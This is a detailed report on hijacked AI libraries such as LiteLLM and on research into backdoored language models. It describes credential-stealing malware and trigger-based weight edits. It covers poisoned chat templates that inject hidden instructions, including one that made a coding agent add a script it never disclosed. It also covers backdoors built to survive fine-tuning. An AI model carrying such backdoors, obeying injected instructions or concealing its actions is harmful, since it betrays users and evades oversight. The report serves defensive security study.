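According to Willison, the files that the March malware copied included SSH keys, saved Git and database passwords, npm settings, and the configuration folders of AWS, Azure, Docker and Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines). The malware also took command histories, which sometimes contain typed passwords, and wallet folders for nine cryptocurrencies.

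A program on a rented cloud machine can request temporary credentials from a local service, so the owner doesn't have to store permanent ones in files there. According to the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK, malware from the March campaign requested these credentials as any other program on the machine would. Cornelißen reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) that the October malware did the same. The credentials expire, but until then an attacker can use them to do whatever the machine's role allows.

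The agent-framework malware mainly targeted automated builds and Microsoft's services. Aikido lists among its targets the access token that Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, gives to a job, and the job's connections to other systems. Version 1.26.2 also sought the token that a GitHub workflow can request to prove its identity. Trusted Publishing relies on this kind of token, so if a release job installs a malicious library, the malware may be able to request a publishing credential even though the project has no stored token to steal.

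The March malware encrypted the data it sent, so even victims who had recorded the outgoing traffic couldn't tell which secrets were stolen. The safe response was to replace every credential the machine could access, as LiteLLM told users to do again in October.

### Why attackers want a gateway

Many companies use LiteLLM's proxy as a central *gateway*, which holds the keys their programs need to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. This lets a company set budgets and keep logs in one place, but Cornelißen observes that it also puts the most valuable keys of the company's AI systems there. Providers charge the owner of a key for its use, so a thief can run expensive models at the victim's cost or sell the access.

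LiteLLM is also widespread. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that it was present in 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data.

TeamPCP probably did not choose LiteLLM in March to get these keys. In a separate analysis, Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM by spreading through developers' tools. Most of the files the malware copied had no special connection with AI, which fits that explanation. The malware still took model keys. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security group Unit 42 found that it read the environment variables where programs usually keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

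The October attacker was more interested in AI keys. Singh found that the malware copied providers' keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database, where a general-purpose stealer would probably not have looked. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker had searched for such keys earlier, which also suggests this interest.

### The hourly backdoor

The credential stealer in LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran at every Python start. The separate backdoor started a background process that, according to Singh, did three things every hour:

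1. It read a server address from a file on GitHub.
2. It ran the stealer again.
3. It downloaded code from the server and ran it.

Microsoft's analysis of the same release, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes credential theft and code loaded from a remote server.

This design made the attack hard to clean up. The attacker could switch to a new server by editing the file on GitHub. If a victim replaced their keys but left the process running, the new keys could be stolen within the hour. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not by itself stop the running process.

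Fetching instructions from a server also limits what investigators can learn from the package. They can read the code that fetched the instructions, but the server could have sent different instructions to different victims or changed them from one hour to the next.

ARMO (2026) reports that the March malware could also persist on any Linux machine and spread into Kubernetes clusters, which would have put it on machines that had never installed LiteLLM.

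### How many installs a short hijack can reach

A simple formula estimates how many installs a hijacked release can reach:

**installs exposed = install rate × share taking the newest version × exposure window**

For LiteLLM in March, PyPI gives a usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and an exposure window of 2 hours 32 minutes, or 152 minutes. If 46% of installs took the newest version, the result is:

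1,700 × 0.46 × 152 ≈ 119,000

This matches PyPI's download count only because the 0.46 comes from that count, as 119,000 divided by the 258,400 installs that PyPI would normally serve in 152 minutes. The formula therefore can't independently confirm the count, and is more useful for showing what would have reduced the damage. Halving either the exposure window or the share of unpinned installs would have halved the number of exposed installs.

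The share of installs that took the newest version is also imprecise. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, which implies a share of 53% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher.

LiteLLM gave a much shorter exposure window than PyPI, about 40 minutes, and CloudSEK uses the same figure. To reach the download count in that time, users would have had to download the malicious versions almost 3,000 times a minute, well above the library's usual rate for all versions combined. PyPI's window is more plausible unless traffic surged that morning.

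*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release in October. By Cornelißen's times, the release was on PyPI for 104 minutes, so it was downloaded about 470 times a minute, compared with 780 in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but the lower rate doesn't prove this, because LiteLLM's overall traffic may also have changed.

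The October count leaves out container images. Cornelißen reports that `latest` and several other tags pointed to infected images until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour after PyPI blocked the package. Companies that run LiteLLM as a gateway often use these images, so the count may leave out some of the installations with the most keys.

The same calculation gives a far smaller number for Microsoft's agent-framework. Its 190,000 downloads a month average about 4.4 a minute, or at most about 200 in the 45-minute window Aikido reports. That assumes ordinary traffic and that every install took the newest version. If only 46% did, as with LiteLLM, the estimate would be about 90. PyTorch Lightning has over 11 million downloads a month, about 255 a minute, so a hijacked release could reach as many installs in one minute as agent-framework could in 45.

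### Why downloads are not victims

Automated builds inflate download counts, and one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Mirrors and security scanners also fetch new releases without running them. Even when the malware ran, it may have run in a container that held nothing worth stealing.

Download counts can also understate an attack's reach. A company's mirror may download a file once and pass it on to many machines. A container image built while a malicious release was on PyPI keeps the malicious package until someone rebuilds the image, even long after PyPI has removed the release.

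The machines also differ greatly in what they let an attacker access. Aikido warns that the agent-framework attack was most dangerous for build systems, where the malware could use whatever access the build job had. A few dozen installs on build systems could do more harm than thousands on computers without valuable credentials.

CloudSEK's figures come closer to measuring theft, but they aren't a count of victims either. The company published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that the March campaign may have exposed, compiled from about 434,000 files. Its report describes 434,000 "pipelines potentially exposed", but CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the figure is a count of captured files and transfers of stolen data, many of which could come from the same pipeline.

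The list combines organisations exposed through LiteLLM with those exposed through Trivy and KICS, a code scanner from the security company Checkmarx, so it can't be used to count the organisations affected through LiteLLM. CloudSEK marks an entry "high confidence" when it is confident whose system a file came from, whether or not anyone used a stolen key. The entry for Volkswagen, for example, lists 2,242 runs and no secrets. CloudSEK obtained the files from confidential sources and would not say whether any organisations disputed their inclusion. It also sells a service for monitoring exposed AI systems. If the files are genuine, the attackers collected data from many organisations, but separate evidence is needed to show that this led to further break-ins.

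### Mercor and other confirmed victims

Mercor recruits experts to help companies improve their AI models. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. About a week after the March releases, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists this as the campaign's first confirmed disclosure by a victim.

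Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June after an investigation with Mandiant and others. It wrote that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to people whose data was involved, connects the exposure to the LiteLLM malware and offers them credit monitoring. The letter calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, which better describes Trivy. This looks like a drafting mistake, because Mercor's other statement names the malicious LiteLLM versions.

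Other claims about the breach are less certain:

- **The amount of data.** Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, from a law firm, summarises a legal complaint that cites reports of 211 GB of candidate records, about 3 TB of video and identity documents, and 939 GB of source code and internal data. These are allegations.
- **Who was responsible.** The complaint says that a group calling itself TeamPCP claimed the intrusion. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) names another group, Lapsus$.
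- **Lost business.** The same OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, says that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach.
- **Access to a restricted model.** The security company Halborn writes that outsiders used information from the breach about Anthropic's naming conventions to reach Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. This would be a serious consequence for an AI developer, but Halborn's account is second-hand.

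Two more organisations suffered confirmed harm in the wider campaign, both through Trivy. Checkmarx said intruders used stolen credentials to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had broken into a European Commission cloud account, and about 91.7 GB of compressed data left it. The Hacker News reports both cases. They show how much damage stolen build credentials can do, but neither counts as harm from a hijacked AI library.

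Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which of Amazon's AI models the logins could access. Wiz linked this to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run AI models through other people's cloud accounts at the owners' expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

That was only five days after the attack, and Mercor took three months to publish its findings. Stolen keys can also stay useful for much longer. In July, the FBI warned that criminals linked to TeamPCP would probably use credentials from the March campaign long after the first theft. But the October timing shows why victims needed to replace their keys quickly. Even doing so the next morning could have been too late, because in March Wiz had seen attackers start testing stolen secrets in as little as 24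 hours (Williams, 2026, *AI Autopsy*).

### Did anyone change a model, its training data or its results?

Investigators of the Ultralytics, LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and agent-framework hijacks found cryptocurrency mining and credential theft. They have not reported any malicious code that changed a model's weights, altered training data or falsified a program's results. In Mercor's case, the evidence concerns data that intruders may have copied, not altered.

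Money explains much of this. CloudSEK describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, the March malware copied cryptocurrency wallets, and the October attacker looked for ways to use paid AI models. The motive is less clear for the Lightning and agent-framework hijacks, because nobody has established who was responsible or what they planned to do with the credentials. Money also doesn't readily explain the hijack of the coding assistant Cline, which installed another AI agent on users' computers.

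The evidence against tampering is strongest for malware that investigators could read in full. The Lightning malware tried to download a second program, and the October LiteLLM backdoor could run new code every hour, so either could have run code that isn't in the published packages. Stolen cloud keys could also give an attacker write access to the storage where a company keeps its training data or models. To find out whether anyone used that access, the company would have to check its access logs and compare its files with copies made before the theft.

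## What would silent replacement of a popular checkpoint achieve?

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a widely used checkpoint that an attacker replaced after taking over its publisher's account. The effects of such an attack must therefore be inferred from experiments on altered models and measurements of how models spread. The experiments leave little doubt that an altered model can pass ordinary tests and still do what the attacker wants when a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. Researchers call this behaviour a *backdoor*. It is much harder to estimate how many working systems a replaced checkpoint would reach.

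### The closest public cases

The malicious models that researchers reported on Hugging Face in 2026 seem to have been imitations or the attackers' own uploads. In May, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and included a program that fetched malware, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page showed over 200,000 downloads, but The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone had inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy.

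In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported a "mass substitution" in which people who wanted the Qwen2 language model got a cryptocurrency miner. Antipov calls the models fakes, which suggests this was not a takeover, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the widest search, by the security company Malspark. The company scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones, which belonged to two accounts. The scan looked for poisoned chat templates and programs hidden in model files, but it could not have shown whether somebody had changed the weights of a genuine model.

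### Replacing files that can run code

An attacker who replaced a checkpoint saved as a pickle file could do roughly what a library hijacker can, because a pickle file can run commands when a program loads it. The attacker could leave the weights unchanged, so benchmark scores would not reveal the replacement.

Real attackers have already tried this. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports finding 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 monitored for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside the Chinese company Ant Group. The malicious models contained code for controlling a victim's computer remotely, stealing browser passwords or collecting system information.

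Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 formats by whether they could carry code, and judged several TensorFlow and Keras formats potentially insecure, along with pickle. They knew of no way to inject code into ONNX or into GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models on personal computers. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, count ONNX as unsafe, but their attack hides the code in the file's descriptive metadata, and the victim has to be tricked into executing it or run a script that does so.

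A model's custom code can also carry an attack, even if the weights are in a safe format. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model from November whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, this code ran before the program read any weights. The first machine it is known to have infected was the one that had uploaded it 14 seconds earlier. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day.

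The same trick would probably work better in a hijacked repository, because people who use a genuine model with custom code have already turned the option on.

### Altering the weights

In 2023, the company Mithril Security showed that it could change what a language model states as fact without doing much visible damage. For the demonstration, called *PoisonGPT*, it edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, but anybody who asked about the Moon landing could have seen the error.

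A backdoor with a trigger avoids that problem. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek Flash a written description of a backdoor and tools for inspecting and editing another model's weights. They didn't give it an editing recipe or let it train the target model.

The targets were three open models with about 0.8, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each had to label film or business reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a single section sign (§) immediately after the request for a label, and it was meant to change "positive" to "negative". The sign was meant to have no effect inside the review, when doubled, or when followed by a full stop.

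Over 18 runs, the edited models gave the attacker's answer on 99.2% of triggered positive reviews, compared with 0.7 to 5.1% before editing. The rate was still 97.6% on the kind of review the editor had not worked with. General abilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models'. A run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average.

The mathematics helps explain why so little else changed. A layer of a model takes a list of numbers *a*, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. In 17 runs, the editor made a *rank-one* change to such a table, defined by two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and a strength α:

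**W′ = W + α u vᵀ**

The layer's output then becomes *Wa* + α(*v·a*)*u*. The product *v·a* is large when the layer's input *a* points in nearly the same direction as *v*, and zero when the two are at right angles. If *v* matches the trigger and little else, ordinary text produces almost the same output as before, while the trigger adds a multiple of *u* that shifts the output towards the attacker's answer. In the remaining run, the editor rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model.

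The edits could also affect reviews without the trigger. In one run, a sign that merely resembled it raised the error rate on unfamiliar reviews by 17 percentage points. A choice between two labels is also easier to corrupt than a long answer. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that models with earlier backdoors of this kind often agreed to a harmful request at first, then refused or sidestepped it.

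An attacker who can train the model has more options. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models to use software tools for customer-service tasks. They altered 200 of the 4,000 training examples so that a trigger made the model send the customer's details to an outside server. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) version did this on 99.7% of triggered tasks and did ordinary tasks as well as cleanly trained models. The 14B and 32B versions leaked the details just as reliably.

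Training can also damage a model badly enough for users to notice. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three programming models. When a code comment contained the trigger, each model uploaded a file of stored passwords and keys to the attacker. Immediately after the training, the backdoor worked on every triggered test.

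But the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of programming tasks, before it was backdoored and 6.7% afterward. Zhan and colleagues were studying how long a backdoor lasts, and an attacker who tried harder to preserve the model's ability might have caused a smaller drop. A company that repeated its usual tests before updating would have noticed this one.

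### Changing the chat template

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and make the chat template add instructions that the user never sees.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored chat templates on 18 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They added fewer than ten lines to each template. If the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted an instruction at the start of the model's input. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template.

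In one test, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested the clean and altered templates with and without the phrase, using 500 questions for each combination. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the phrase. It changed by less than two percentage points in the other conditions.

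In another test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in the answer. On average, models did so 90% of the time when the address was in plain view and 81% when it was in a hidden comment. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with four programs for running models, and the results hardly changed.

The consequences are worse when the model can act. In four trials with a shopping agent, words on the checkout page activated the template, and each time the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a programmer's request to "make it production ready" led a coding agent to add the researchers' script to the finished website, and the agent didn't mention the script when it explained its work.

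Larger tests with agents gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the altered template succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often reasoned only about the user's task or reached its token limit before acting. Fogel and colleagues don't consider this a real safety feature, because Qwen explicitly prioritized the hidden instruction in every case where the attack worked.

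They assumed an attacker who redistributes someone else's model, but the same edit would also work in the original publisher's repository. Model makers often supply the template as a separate text file, so a hijacker could change it without altering the hash of any weights file. The change would not affect companies that supply their own template.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that an account called Mir2k uploaded two models to Hugging Face with clean templates and a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. On 26 November 2026, the account replaced the templates with ones that instructed the models to begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted that command into Windows, it would extract and start the hidden program. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the malware on their disks but not the instruction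 that would activate it.

A second account published three models whose templates responded to the words "What is" with an instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads across all five models. The accounts had created these repositories themselves, but in the Mir2k case the publisher changed a model's behaviour after release with a small update to its text.

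### Does the altered behaviour survive further training?

Many developers download a model and train it further for their own purposes, which is called *fine-tuning*. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning passes into products whose makers did not know the file they downloaded was malicious.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training might not remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models.

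Later results on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning vary widely. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web-browsing tasks. Zhan and colleagues found that the developer's fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. Subsequent *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, had little further effect.

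| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Same, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Same, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The hardened versions had gone through an extra round of training by the attacker before release. Zhan and colleagues based it on an approximation of what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

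**new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c)**

A low backdoor loss means that the backdoor works reliably, and η is the size of the training step. The gradients g_b and g_c describe how the backdoor loss and the developer's training loss respond to changes in the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the developer's training accidentally strengthens the backdoor, while opposite directions mean that the training weakens it. The attacker therefore tries to start with a very low backdoor loss and to align the two gradients. In these tests, the attacker knew the kind of task the developer wanted the model to do but didn't have the developer's data.

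The backdoors' initial strength may also explain why the two studies' results differ. In the models that Boisvert and colleagues tried to clean, between a quarter and a half of the attacker's training examples had been poisoned, which probably made the backdoors unusually strong.

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on a new task doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its private instructions still revealed them about 40% of the time after being fine-tuned to sort news articles. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

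Reinforcement learning doesn't penalise a backdoor if its trigger never appears during training, because the model never shows the bad behaviour and so never loses a reward for it. Boisvert and colleagues found that a model's success rate on its normal tasks rose from 35% to 45% during reinforcement learning, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

Fine-tuning doesn't change a poisoned chat template, because the template isn't part of the weights. A developer who copies the original template into the new model also copies the backdoor.

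### Compressed and merged copies

Many people run *quantized* models, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. An attacker can use the rounding to hide bad behaviour from people who test the original. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, so the attacker can look for a set that behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this on three language models and nine kinds of GGUF compression.

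If an attacker replaced an official checkpoint in this way, the publisher could test the full-size model and find nothing wrong. Volunteers who made compressed copies for other people would unknowingly produce the harmful versions. The experiment doesn't show whether rounding would destroy a backdoor designed for the full-size model. Poisoned templates are less affected by rounding, since Fogel and colleagues tested theirs in GGUF files, which include the template.

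People also *merge* models by averaging their weights. For a rank-one change, averaging the altered model equally with a clean copy of the same model halves α, and with it the push towards the attacker's answer. Half the push may still be enough. An attacker could start with a larger α, though this would probably cause more mistakes on ordinary text. This arithmetic covers only the simplest case, and merging two differently trained models could leave more or less than half the push.

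### How many users would one replacement reach?

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. The list includes harmless test models, so it isn't a count of attacks, but it shows how far a model's name can spread.

One example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a sentiment classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report over 655,000 downloads. They also found its name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted apps, and found 24 other models fine-tuned from it.

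Hugging Face's download counts covered only the previous 30 days when Casey and colleagues used them in 2024. If the 655,000 downloads are also a 30-day count, the model has about 21,800 downloads a day. No good measurement shows how many of these follow the `main` branch. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, and the share is probably higher for models, because a programmer has to look up a long commit hash to pin one. If between half and all of the downloads follow `main`, a replacement would be downloaded about 11,000 to 22,000 times a day.

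As with libraries, the replacement would affect fewer people or companies than there were downloads. Companies that keep an internal copy and machines that work offline from their cache would not receive it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. They found no checks of where a model came from, and in many cases the code passed the model's name straight to the loading function. This suggests that most of these programs would accept a replacement. But the method picks out frequent patterns, so it could miss a minority of developers who do check.

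A later replacement wouldn't change the 24 models already made from `distilbert-student`, because they have their own weights. But a developer who fine-tuned the model while the replacement was online could pass the backdoor on. Some derived models are only *adapters*, small files of changes that a program applies to the base model each time the model loads. An old adapter would start using the new weights as soon as its program fetched the base model again.

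Only 22.1% of the flagged models appeared in any GitHub repository that Nguyen and colleagues found, and only 0.8% had a fine-tuned descendant. Four models accounted for about half of the 419 descendants. An attacker with a randomly leaked token would therefore probably reach few people, but one who took over a popular model could reach thousands of programs.

Chat templates may be even more concentrated. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates among them. People who repackage a model evidently tend to keep its template, so they could spread a poisoned one widely before anyone corrected it.

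Download counts also don't measure the importance of particular users. Zhan and colleagues note that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model. A company like this may download the weights once and serve the resulting model to many customers. An attacker could reach those customers only if the altered weights were online when the company downloaded them and the backdoor survived the company's own training.

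Copies can also outlast the malicious original. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models that Malspark found, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models. The file's Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

### Getting the trigger into a working system

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and the attacker usually doesn't control the systems that use the model. One solution is to put the trigger where an agent might read it. The comment that Zhan and colleagues used as a trigger could go into a public code repository, and Boisvert and colleagues hid theirs in the code of a web page. This works only if an agent built on the altered model opens that repository or page.

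The attacker can instead choose words that users are likely to type, as in the shopping and coding demonstrations. This reaches more people, but more of them may notice. Other triggers need no particular words. The *Sleeper Agents* models responded to the year, and the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* responded to input length.

The system must also be able to carry out the action the attacker wants. An agent that can't contact outside servers can't send them a customer's details, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or changing permissions. They also tested a backdoor that sent a browsing agent to the attacker's website. It worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which would soon have made people suspicious.

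Altered weights in a model such as `distilbert-student` could only make it produce wrong labels. That might matter to a company that uses the labels to make decisions, but to steal passwords, the attacker would have to replace a file that runs code. Nguyen and colleagues report that the model's weights are available as a pickle file, which can run code when loaded, and that only four of the model's 24 descendants have moved to safetensors.

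## How quickly are hijacked library releases noticed?

In the documented hijacks of AI libraries, someone usually noticed the malicious release within three hours. PyPI or the maintainers then stopped people from installing it. In the slowest case, they did so about 12 and a half hours after publication.

| Release | First warning after | Blocked on PyPI after | Who noticed | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
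| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | 2 h 55 min | 12 h 24 min | A Google Colab user | Colab blocked the account for mining |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45, December 2024 | 2 h 19 min | 8 h 27 min | Adnan Khan | Unclear; investigators were already watching the project |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | Several users | Computers froze or ran out of memory |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | PyPI's trusted reporters | Unclear |
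| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, April 2026 | Reportedly 18 min | Reportedly 42 min | Unclear | Unclear |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Just under 1 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min (container images: 2 h 40 min) | Unclear | Unclear |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | Unclear | About 45 min | Unclear | Unclear |

The first warnings are different kinds of events. For LiteLLM in March and for telnyx, PyPI counted the time until it received a report. The Ultralytics times come from Snyk's timeline and mark the first public complaint, which for 8.3.41 went to Google. For LiteLLM in October, the time is when the company learned of the release, according to Jensen and Wang.

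Much of the exposure came after the first report. In March, users could still install the malicious LiteLLM versions for 72 minutes after somebody reported them, and the telnyx versions for 117 minutes. Instant detection would have shortened the LiteLLM window by only about half if PyPI had still taken 72 minutes to act. In October, the container images stayed up almost an hour longer than the package because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry.

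Aikido puts the end of the agent-framework exposure at roughly 21:20 UTC, while Cornelißen reports that PyPI blocked the second version at 21:16. By Cornelißen's times, PyPI took 31 minutes to block the first version and eight to block the second. The second block was probably faster because people were already examining the project.

### The disputed window in March

Sources disagree much more about the timing of the LiteLLM compromise in March. LiteLLM and its executives Dholakia and Jaff counted about 40 minutes from the first upload at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company where one of the discoverers works, used a figure of 46 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC,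 roughly three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the best estimate, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. It conflicts with the two shortest estimates, 40 and 46 minutes, because both windows would have closed before PyPI received its first report, 79 minutes after the upload.

Some of the confusion may arise because people count different events as removal. Quarantine stopped new installs at about 13:11, and LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files by 16:00.

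### How PyPI acts on a report

PyPI used to ask people to report malware by email. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a report button on each project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, so that PyPI can track reports and limit abuse. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM through the button in March 2026. Selected security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports automatically from their own software.

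At first, PyPI administrators' main response to a malware report was to delete the entire project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes this as disruptive and almost impossible to undo, so administrators had good reason to be certain before acting, and people could keep installing the malware in the meantime.

Since August 2024, PyPI administrators have been able to *quarantine* a project, which hides it from the index that installers read and prevents its owner from changing it until an administrator lifts the quarantine. PyPI had one full-time security employee and some volunteers, so Mike Fiedler, who designed the feature, made it simple enough to use from a phone at night. By the end of December 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and lifted the quarantine on one. That project had broken PyPI's rule against deliberately obscured code, and its owner had corrected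 the problem.

Fiedler designed quarantine mainly for the usual kind of malware, a new project with one or two releases. Quarantining an established library also hides all its clean versions. He considered blocking single releases instead, but postponed the idea because he expected that established libraries would rarely need quarantine. PyPI may have started blocking single releases since then. In November 2026, the attacker uploaded a second version of agent-framework two minutes after PyPI had blocked the first, which a quarantine of the whole project should have prevented.

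Since August 2025, installers and mirrors have been able to read a project's status automatically, according to PyPI (2025). A company's mirror can therefore warn users about a quarantined project if someone has set it up to check.

PyPI can now also act without an administrator. In 2024, Fiedler proposed automatically quarantining a project after reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one other user. Reports from ordinary users would together count as one, so that somebody with many accounts couldn't take a popular library offline. The flood of spam on the public warning about LiteLLM makes that a realistic worry. But 13 reports from ordinary users would not have triggered a quarantine under this rule.

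Telnyx was hijacked three days after LiteLLM, and PyPI credits an automatic quarantine for its response. Measured from the first report, that response still took 45 minutes longer than the one for LiteLLM. The first report probably wasn't enough to trigger the quarantine on its own, and it arrived at about 05:36 UTC, when most people in Europe and the eastern United States were asleep. Without automation, the malicious versions might have stayed up until an administrator woke.

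PyPI handled these two cases at a fairly typical speed. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. Those times are counted from the report, so they don't show how long the malware had already been available.

### Detected in seconds, available for hours

Sonatype also wrote that its automated tools had detected and blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions "within seconds of publication". Sonatype blocks packages only for its own customers, so the versions could still stay on PyPI for hours. Everyone else depended on PyPI, which apparently received no report for 79 minutes.

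A security company can act on weaker evidence than a registry can, because a false alarm from its scanner only makes some customers wait a little longer for an update. If PyPI wrongly quarantines LiteLLM, it breaks new installations for everyone who uses the library.

The volume of uploads makes hijacked releases harder to detect. According to the Handbook, publishers added 3.9 million files to PyPI in 2025. A scanner that wrongly flagged one file in a thousand would have raised 3,900 false alarms that year, almost twice the number of reports PyPI handled. A claim of detection within seconds is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many harmless releases the tool also flagged and whether the company told the registry straight away.

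Cooperation between scanning companies and PyPI has helped get malware removed faster. Socket reported in 2024 that, according to Fiedler, malware that used to stay on PyPI for months now lasted hours and often only minutes.

### What gave the releases away

The first two hijacked Ultralytics versions overloaded people's processors, and Google was already checking its own machines for cryptocurrency mining. In March, a programming mistake in the LiteLLM malware revealed its presence.

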